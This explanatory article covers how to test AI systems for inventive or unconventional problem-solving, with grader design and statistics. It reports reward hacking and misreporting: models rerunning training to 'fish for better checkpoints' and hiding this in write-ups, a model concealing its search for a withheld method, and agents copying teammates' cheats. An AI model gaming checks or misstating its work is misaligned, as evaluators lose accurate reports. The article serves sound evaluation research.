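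Lean can certify that every step of the proof is valid, but not that its method is original. Specialists have to understand the argument before they can judge that, and they have had about two weeks. Bloom suggests asking whether a method is new or a synthesis, whether it solves other problems, and whether it changes how people understand the field. There are some early signs that the methods might solve other problems. Alpöge and Claude's work also proves the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions, though mathematicians would expect a good proof to extend that way. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper about finding shortest routes, already cites the spanning-tree algorithm, but a citation is not evidence that it uses the same method. Bloom thinks the full answer can take years or decades.

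Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and AI found a counterexample to the conjectured limit. It used deep results from class field theory, a branch of number theory that researchers did not normally use on such problems. The result is a very good example of AI finding a working method that few people would try, although anyone who requires new theory will say that AI only recombined existing knowledge. Most human mathematics also combines known techniques, so most mathematicians would fail a test that gave credit only for new theory.

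### A discovery kept from the model

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether a model can match a discovery that people have already made but the model hasn't seen. Owen and Bye (2026) describe the first round in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a way of training language models that *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced in January.

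Many training methods tell a model only whether its answer passed or failed. SDPO also uses feedback such as an error message:

1. The model attempts a task, for example by writing a program, and receives the feedback.
2. The same model reads the feedback and recalculates how probable each part of its original attempt should have been.
3. Training moves the model's first guesses towards these better-informed ones.

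Suppose the model gave a faulty line of code a probability of 60%, but would give it only 10% when the error message is added to its input. Training then uses the model's own revised probability to make that line less likely next time, so the model doesn't have to write a second attempt.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had learned from data that predated SDPO. Each got 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access and a strong existing training method as a baseline, and had to invent something better. Their score was the share of the human method's gain that they achieved:

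$$G = \frac{s_{\text{AI}} - s_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{human}} - s_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, for instance, a new method that scored 51.5 would achieve 15% of SDPO's improvement. An important strength of this grader is that a model can get full marks with a method that looks nothing like SDPO.

Sol's method initially appeared to achieve 35% of the gain, but it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared results after equal training time. The method also seemed to copy earlier work. In the full report of the same title, Owen (2026) puts Fable 5's share of the gain at 2%, effectively no improvement.

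Both models overstated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best ones, a practice that also inflates leaderboard scores. Fable 5 wrote in its private notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up. An automatic grader relying on the write-ups would have recorded two successes.

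By the time Epoch AI finished its report, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its write-up did not mention SDPO, although the model had searched the code it was given for that name. Its score was mostly evidence that it remembered the method. A withheld discovery may work as a test for less than a year, so testers need a supply of new ones.

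The newer models still fell short of SDPO's published results, and so did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the paper. A model can have the right idea and fail to make it work, so the 15% and 2% don't measure inventiveness alone. The difference between a model's score with the paper and its score without it would be a better measure of what the missing idea was worth.

The comparison also favors humans, because SDPO is a method that worked well enough to publish, and many teams must have tried other ideas that year and failed. A fairer comparison would give several human researchers the same task, baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours. With only one discovery so far, the result is weak evidence about other kinds of research.

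### Research questions with unpublished answers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) avoided the memory problem in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by using papers that were not yet public. They gave an AI agent the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked some of each paper's authors to review the agent's paper on the same question as if for that conference. They call this a *shadow evaluation*. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data that a model for tabular data was built to handle.

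The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired nearly every technical fault by themselves. Of the 11 collaborators who had made a prediction about this, 9 had not expected it. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the human authors' first ideas, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them after weak results. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

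The agents also had other AI systems review their drafts, and the reviews raised many of the problems that the experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of running the better experiments they needed. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at doing it. However, both papers were bad, so the AI reviewers might have rejected good papers too.

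The missing ability may not have been creativity. The reviewers gave the persona paper 3 out of 4 for originality, its best mark, and only 1 for clarity. The study's collaborators disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or got locked into a mistaken view. The study covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. When one question was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, nearly all the same failures occurred, so the first harness probably did not cause them.

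The alternative is to submit AI-written papers to ordinary reviewers who don't know who wrote them. This removes one bias but brings back the problem of selection. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a company that submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted, and it can report only the acceptances.

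These failures do not contradict the November proofs. The models were older, and the tasks offered different feedback, which matters a great deal. An AI working on a proof can use Lean to check whether a step is valid and try again thousands of times, but these agents had no comparable way to check whether an experiment was worth running.

### Physics up to 1911

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much more demanding withheld-discovery test. According to *'It's Soon'*, an October 2026 article in The Free Press Journal, he would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Few people would deny that general relativity was a new idea, and physicists can check the result.

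They would need to check it in more than one way. Astronomers in 1911 already knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity gives an extra turn per orbit of

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi G M}{a(1-e^2)c^2},$$

where *M* is the Sun's mass, *a* and *e* describe the size and shape of the orbit, *G* is the gravitational constant and *c* is the speed of light. For Mercury this comes to 43 arcseconds per century. But the astronomer Asaph Hall had already matched the figure in 1894 by slightly changing the exponent in Newton's law of gravity, so a grader that looked only at Mercury would accept the wrong theory. A correct theory should also predict that starlight passing the edge of the Sun bends by about 1.75 arcseconds, roughly twice what Einstein calculated in 1911.

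Keeping later knowledge out of the training data would be difficult. A modern introduction to an old book, or a wrongly dated article, could give away the answer. So could the question itself, since a request to describe gravity as the curvature of space and time contains the main idea. Far less text also survives from before 1911 than is used to train a modern model. If the system failed to derive general relativity, it might have lacked imagination, or it might not have been good enough at physics. Testers could check by giving it problems that physicists could already solve in 1911. Its failure would suggest a lack of imagination only if it solved those.

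## Building a test of unconventional problem-solving

Withheld discoveries are scarce, but a company or research group can build a cheaper test from ordinary problems that have more than one solution. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Define the ability, including what does not count.
2. Choose problems whose results a grader can check whatever the method.
3. Record how people and older models solve them.
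4. Grade the outcome, not the method.
5. Review passing solutions for exploits.
6. Compare the scores with results outside the test.
7. Replace problems after use.

### The ability and the problems

The test should measure how well a system finds a method that works, follows the written rules and differs from what most competent solvers try first. Recalling a published trick or describing an ordinary plan in unusual words would not count. Designers also have to decide whether to test if a system can find another method when the usual one fails, or if it looks for one even when the usual one would work.

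Suppose a bakery has two vans and must get bread to 12 cafés by 8 a.m. The AI system works in a simulated town, where it can send the vans anywhere and see the traffic. Most solvers would look for a better order of stops. A less obvious plan is for the vans to meet halfway and exchange part of their loads. Altering the delivery record so that the bread appears to have arrived would be an exploit.

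The grader should check whether the bread is in each café at 8 a.m. and ignore the route. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends grading what an agent produced, because agents regularly find valid approaches that designers did not expect. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for complex tasks. If the bakery also cares about speed limits, the rules should mention them and the simulator should record the vans' speeds.

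Even a grader that checks only results can be too strict. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. Among other faults, the grader rejected 96.12 because the stored answer was 96.124991…. The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed the grader and the tasks and used a less restrictive harness.

Anthropic defines a good task as one where two experts would independently agree on whether an answer passes. It also recommends running a known solution through the grader to prove that the task is solvable. A test of unconventional problem-solving needs at least two known solutions, one that uses the usual method and one that doesn't, because a grader that accepts the first may reject the second.

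Building hundreds of problems before trying any is risky. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI suggests releasing a few of the harder ones early to see whether current models already solve them. Burnham also recommends choosing tasks that people care about in themselves, so that a score is informative even if it doesn't generalise far. For example, a delivery company would learn more from problems about vans than from problems about water jars.

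### Recording the usual methods

Designers know the problem too well to judge for themselves which method is conventional. They should have competent people solve the problem with the same rules, tools and information as the AI, and record each person's method, time and cost.

Suppose 40 people solve the bakery problem. Thirty change the order of stops, eight move cafés from one van's list to the other's, and two have the vans exchange loads. The rarity of a method is

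$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{reference solutions that use the method}}{\text{all reference solutions}},$$

so the three methods have rarities of 0.25, 0.80 and 0.95.

Forty solutions are enough for a rough figure. If half of all solvers use a method, its share in a sample of 40 will usually fall between 35% and 65%. How the designers group the solutions can affect the figure more. If 15 of the 30 people who changed the order of stops put the nearest café first and the other 15 put the busiest first, designers could count these as two methods. Each would then have a rarity of 0.625 instead of 0.25, even though the solutions were the same. The designers should therefore settle the groups before they test any new system, and have two people sort the solutions separately.

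Solutions from older models need their own reference set, separate from the human one. If most older models exchange loads but few people do, a new model that exchanges loads is unusual by human standards but typical of AI. Pooling the two sets would hide this difference and make the result depend on how many human and AI solutions the designers happened to collect. Ten runs of one model carry less information than one run each of ten different models, because runs of the same model tend to be similar.

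### Blocking the usual method

One way to test whether a system can work without the conventional method is to forbid that method. *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this with 199 easy programming problems. After GPT-4 solved a problem, the researchers banned one technique it had used, such as a loop. They repeated this up to five times, adding a ban each time. For comparison, they collected 30 correct human solutions to each original problem.

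A solution scored zero if it was wrong or broke a ban. Otherwise, its score was the share of its techniques that none of the 30 people had used. The results for GPT-4, now an old model, show how several abilities affect such a score:

| Bans | Correct programs | Programs that obeyed every ban | Techniques no human had used | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.1% | 100% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
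| 1 | 11.6% | 75.4% | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 33.0% | 12.4% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 14.4% | 15.3% | 0% |

GPT-4 used more unusual techniques as the bans accumulated, but it also ignored more of the bans. A final score of zero could mean that the model lacked ingenuity, wrote bad code or didn't follow instructions.

The human comparison was also uneven, because the people had worked without the bans imposed on the AI. If loops are forbidden, many programmers will use recursion, in which a function calls itself. Yet an AI's recursive solution would still count as new if none of the 30 people had needed recursion. Reference solutions should come from people working under the same restrictions as the AI.

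*CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds a check that each restricted problem still has a solution. One model adds a ban that rules out the latest solution, and a second model has a few attempts to find a new one. If the second model fails, the process stops. This guards against impossible problems, but it also discards any problem that the second model can't solve, including some that a more inventive solver could. Human solutions would help to recover those problems.

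The benchmark also includes a set of problems about combining ideas. Three experts reviewed 300 of the benchmark's problems and judged 89.1% valid. A program's score is its correctness multiplied by its distance from a standard solution. On a sample, rankings by this score agreed fairly well with experts' rankings of creativity (a correlation of 0.78). In one family of models, the larger ones were more often correct, but their programs were no further from the standard solutions, and sometimes closer. This pattern may not hold outside that family, since Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored higher than one of its models on both correctness and distance.

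Building the block into the problem is better than stating it as a ban, because a system could score badly on a ban by ignoring the instruction. In the bakery example, the designers could close a bridge so that the vans can't finish on time if each delivers only the bread it loaded at the bakery, but can if they exchange loads. A program can confirm that the first approach fails by checking all 13!, or about 6.2 billion, ways to divide the 12 cafés between the two vans and order the stops.

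A system might fail the blocked problem because it never thinks of the exchange, or because it thinks of it and gets the timing wrong. Giving the problem in three versions separates these causes. In this invented case, each percentage is the success rate over many similar problems:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Usual method available | 90% |
| Usual method blocked | 40% |
| Usual method blocked, with a hint that names another method | 85% |

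Blocking the usual method lowers the system's score by 50 points, and the hint restores 45 of them. Most of the loss therefore comes from failing to find the other method, not from failing to carry it out. A model can attempt all three versions of a problem if it starts each time with no memory of the others. People would remember the earlier versions, so each person should see only one.

### Leaving the method open

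The alternative is to leave every method available and give extra credit for one that is rarer or uses fewer resources. This is closer to ordinary work, where nobody blocks the usual method to make people more inventive. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends optimisation tasks, such as making a numerical program run as fast as possible. These tasks have no maximum score, so they can remain useful after AI has passed the best human result.

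When an open test rewards only rare answers, a good solver may look unimaginative. Someone who knows five ways to deliver the bread will sensibly choose the simplest, and the grader can't see the other four. Rewarding more efficient solutions gives solvers a reason to look further. The designers can choose problems like Luchins's water jars, where the familiar method works but another takes much less effort. If the usual delivery plan takes 60 kilometres of driving and exchanging loads cuts that to 40, a system that finds the exchange saves the bakery a third of the distance.

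| | Usual method blocked | Method left open |
|---|---|---|
| A success is evidence that the system | can find another method | solved the problem, perhaps in an unusual or cheaper way |
| A failure could also mean that | the other method was too hard to carry out | the problem itself was too hard |
| A conventional solution | fails | passes with little or no extra credit |
| Reference solutions | people facing the same block | people free to use any method |

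The blocked design is better for finding out what a system can do. A buyer who wants to know what it will do unprompted should use the open design and reward lower cost, but the score has to include every cost that matters. If it leaves out drivers' wages, a plan that saves fuel by keeping both vans waiting for an hour will look better than it is.

### Strict and loose graders

Any grader that is open to unexpected methods will also be open to some exploits. Suppose 100 attempts seem to succeed. Sixty use the usual method, 25 use a valid unconventional one and 15 are exploits. Two graders might treat them like this:

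| Grader | Usual solutions accepted | Unconventional solutions accepted | Exploits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 59 of 60 | 8 of 25 | 1 of 15 |
| Loose | 60 of 60 | 24 of 25 | 12 of 15 |

The strict grader rejects 17 of the 25 solutions that the test is meant to find. The loose grader accepts 36 unusual attempts, but a third of them are exploits. Making the loose grader stricter would probably exclude some exploits and some valid solutions, because a program can't easily tell them apart when its designers foresaw neither.

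Exploits are especially harmful in a test that rewards rare methods. Few people in the reference group will have cheated, so an exploit usually looks very rare and can score higher than an honest solution.

A reasonable compromise is to use a loose automatic grader and have reviewers check what it accepts. They should read every unusual solution that passes, since most exploits will be among these, and a random sample of the ordinary ones. They should also check some failures for valid solutions the grader rejected. If they read 60 randomly chosen failures and find none that deserved to pass, about 5% of all failures could still be valid solutions.

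How a test scores exploits can affect the result more than any other scoring choice. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. Counting cheating attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

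A test of unconventional problem-solving should count exploits as failures in the main score, because the system did not do the task. But a system that used an exploit might have been able to solve the problem without one. The designers should publish the number of exploits, close the loophole and give the problem to every system again.

### Written rules and blind review

NIST, the American standards agency, defines cheating in a test by whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, not by whether the model broke a stated rule or knew it was doing wrong. This definition suits measurement because a test that accepts unintended solutions may be measuring something other than what it was designed to measure. Taken literally, however, it could rule out every unexpected method, because designers can't have intended a method they never thought of. Designers need to write down what a solution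 must achieve and must not do, and leave everything else open.

NIST found faults in its rules when it reviewed its records. In a cybersecurity test, it had told models not to look up additional details about a software flaw. This forbade a reasonable method, since human researchers would normally inspect the program's source code. The new version lets models inspect the code but bars them from looking up published analyses of the flaw. NIST recommends that instructions include all the rules evaluators intend to enforce, and no others.

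*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) showed in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents that rules alone do not prevent cheating. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty check that no honest solution could pass. Every agent's instructions forbade cheating and allowed it to stop and report the fault. Agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted cheated 94% of the time, compared with 4% for those that saw only honest work.

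In one experiment, 34% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat went on to cheat, even though an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Agents working alone cheated much more often when told in their instructions that passing the visible check would count as acceptance.

These rates come from problems designed to tempt the agents, and most of the experiments used a single model, so they don't measure how often agents cheat on ordinary benchmarks. They also varied greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in every case, and in one large experiment all 3,055 agents did so on a second problem. But the results support some precautions. Each attempt should start without access to earlier attempts or their grades, and the instructions should give the system a way to report that a problem is broken. If a company will use its agents in teams, it should also test them in teams, since how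 a model behaves on its own may be a poor guide to how it behaves in a group.

After the attempts, reviewers should work without knowing which system produced each solution. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a good model. According to Burnham, two judges mark each answer against a detailed guide and can revise the guide when an unforeseen solution appears. Google submitted its AI's answers anonymously, so they went through the same process as the students' answers. A review for this test could work in the same way:

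1. Remove system names and put the solutions in random order.
2. Have two reviewers decide separately whether each solution achieves the required result and keeps to the written rules.
3. Ask a third reviewer to settle disagreements.
4. If the rules don't cover a case, calculate the score with and without it, and improve the rules for the next round.
5. Apply each decision to every solution that uses the same method.

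Language models can do some of the first reading. NIST initially set its AI reviewers to flag too much, so that people could discard the false alarms. The AI reviewers became more reliable when NIST gave them the intended solution. In this test, however, a reviewer who knows the intended solution may treat any other as suspicious. Reviewers should look more closely at a solution that differs from the intended one, but never reject it for being different.

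Blind review is only a partial remedy because reviewers may recognise a model's style, miss an exploit that looks like a legitimate solution, or lack the expertise to judge an unfamiliar method. They should be able to run the solution and ask a specialist, and the test's report should state how often reviewers disagreed.

### A worked example

The following results are invented. Two systems attempt the same 60 problems in an open test, and reviewers check every solution the grader accepted.

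| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the grader | 42 (70%) | 30 (50%) |
| Exploits | 6 | 0 |
| Valid solutions | 36 (60%) | 30 (50%) |
| Average rarity of valid solutions | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Rarity-weighted score | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The rarity-weighted score is an average over all 60 problems, in which each valid solution counts as its rarity and each failure or exploit counts as zero. For A this is 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15, and for B it is 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30. B scores higher even though A solved more problems, because B used unusual methods more often.

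The review greatly changed the comparison. If it had missed A's six exploits and no reference solver had used those methods, each would have had a rarity of 1, and A's score would have been (36 × 0.25 + 6)/60 = 0.25, close to B's.

A's lead in valid solutions could easily be due to chance. Treating the two sets of results as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{60} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{60}} \approx 0.09,$$

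or 9 points, so a lead of 10 points is only slightly larger than one standard error. Before the review, A had led by 20 points with about the same standard error, and the designers could have announced a statistically significant win that depended on exploits.

Designers should work out how many problems they need before they start. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points at the usual 5% significance level, each system must attempt about

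$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.5)}{0.1^2} \approx 385$$

problems. With only 60, the test can reliably detect differences of about 25 points or more.

Because both systems attempt the same problems, the designers can compare them problem by problem. If the systems tend to succeed and fail on the same ones, with a correlation of 0.5, about 190 problems would be enough. Collecting 40 reference solutions for each problem, at half an hour per solution, would still take people 3,800 hours. A small group might do better to build 60 good problems and make no claims about small differences.

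B's lead in the rarity-weighted score is more convincing. The lead's standard error depends on how much rarity varies between solutions, but it can't exceed 0.075, so the lead of 0.15 is at least two standard errors. This calculation treats the grouping of methods as fixed. If another reasonable grouping reversed the order, the designers should not claim that B was more unconventional.

### The value of an unusual method

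If a bakery's bread arrives on time at the same cost, a plan few others would use is worth no more to the bakery than a common one. It may be worth less, because staff will find it harder to check and repeat. By this argument, the rarity-weighted score in the example rewards B for being different even though B solves fewer problems.

The objection is right about rarity as a measure of value, and a single combined score should never decide which system to buy. Rarity is still useful for describing how a system works, if designers report it alongside the success rate and the cost. A reader can then see that A succeeds more often and B works differently, and decide which matters for the job. Tan and colleagues similarly report the variety of a model's ideas separately from whether its solutions work.

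Unusual methods can help when the usual ones fail, and test designers can measure that benefit directly. Suppose B solved 15 of the 24 problems that A did not. A company using both systems would solve 51 of the 60 problems, or 85%, compared with 60% using A alone. Some of this gain might come just from having another attempt, so the company should also let A retry its 24 failures. If A then solves only five, B's different approach has a benefit that neither its success rate nor the rarity of its methods measures.

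### Checking the scores against real results

The test also needs an outside criterion, or it may measure only skill at this kind of puzzle. Epoch AI suggests using places where people already judge one another's work, such as law reviews, short-story competitions and awards for research papers. People were judging work this way before anyone wanted to test AI, so their standards don't depend on the benchmark.

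A suitable criterion for unconventional problem-solving would be success on real problems that the usual method had failed to solve. An engineering company could collect 100 faults that its staff had failed to fix. Each AI system would propose a repair for every fault, and engineers who didn't know the source of each proposal would decide which ones were safe to try. The criterion would be the number of repairs that worked. The company should choose the faults and the rules for judging the repairs before it sees the systems' test scores.

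As with creativity scores, the designers have to allow for general ability. They can do so by fitting an equation such as

$$y = b_0 + b_1 g + b_2 u + e,$$

where *y* is a system's number of successful repairs, *g* is its general ability, *u* is its score on the new test and *e* is error. The new test adds information if *b*<sub>2</sub> is clearly above zero and if including *u* improves predictions for systems that the designers left out when fitting the equation.

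The measure of general ability, *g*, has to be accurate, or *u* can appear to add information only because it is another rough measure of the same ability. For a test that blocks the usual method, a particularly useful control is each system's success on the same problems with that method available. Two systems that do equally well on the unblocked versions have similar knowledge of the subject, so a difference on the blocked versions is more likely to reflect their ability to find another method.

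If the test score and the repairs have a true correlation of 0.5 after allowing for general ability, this check needs about 30 systems to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the correlation is 0.3, it needs about 86. Models from the same company tend to resemble one another, so a real study would need more systems than this. Until someone has done such a study, the designers should claim only that a high score is evidence that a system can solve unusual versions of these problems.

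### Replacing used problems

A problem loses much of its value as a test once its unconventional solution is known, so designers should keep most problems private and publish a few as examples. Bean and colleagues recommend marking test files with a *canary string*, a unique piece of text that helps developers find the files and remove them from training data. The string does not help developers find text that describes the solution in other words.

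Testing a company's model over the internet can also reveal the problems to the company. It is safest to replace each problem after one round. Changing only the names and numbers is not enough, since a model that has learned the idea of exchanging loads can use it in any town. To compare results across rounds, the designers can run older systems on the new problems or keep some old problems with no sign of having leaked.

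Reference solutions also become outdated. If drivers learn to exchange loads and half of a new reference group does so, the method's rarity falls from 0.95 to 0.50. The method still delivers the bread just as well, but using it is no longer good evidence that a system can find a method few solvers would try.
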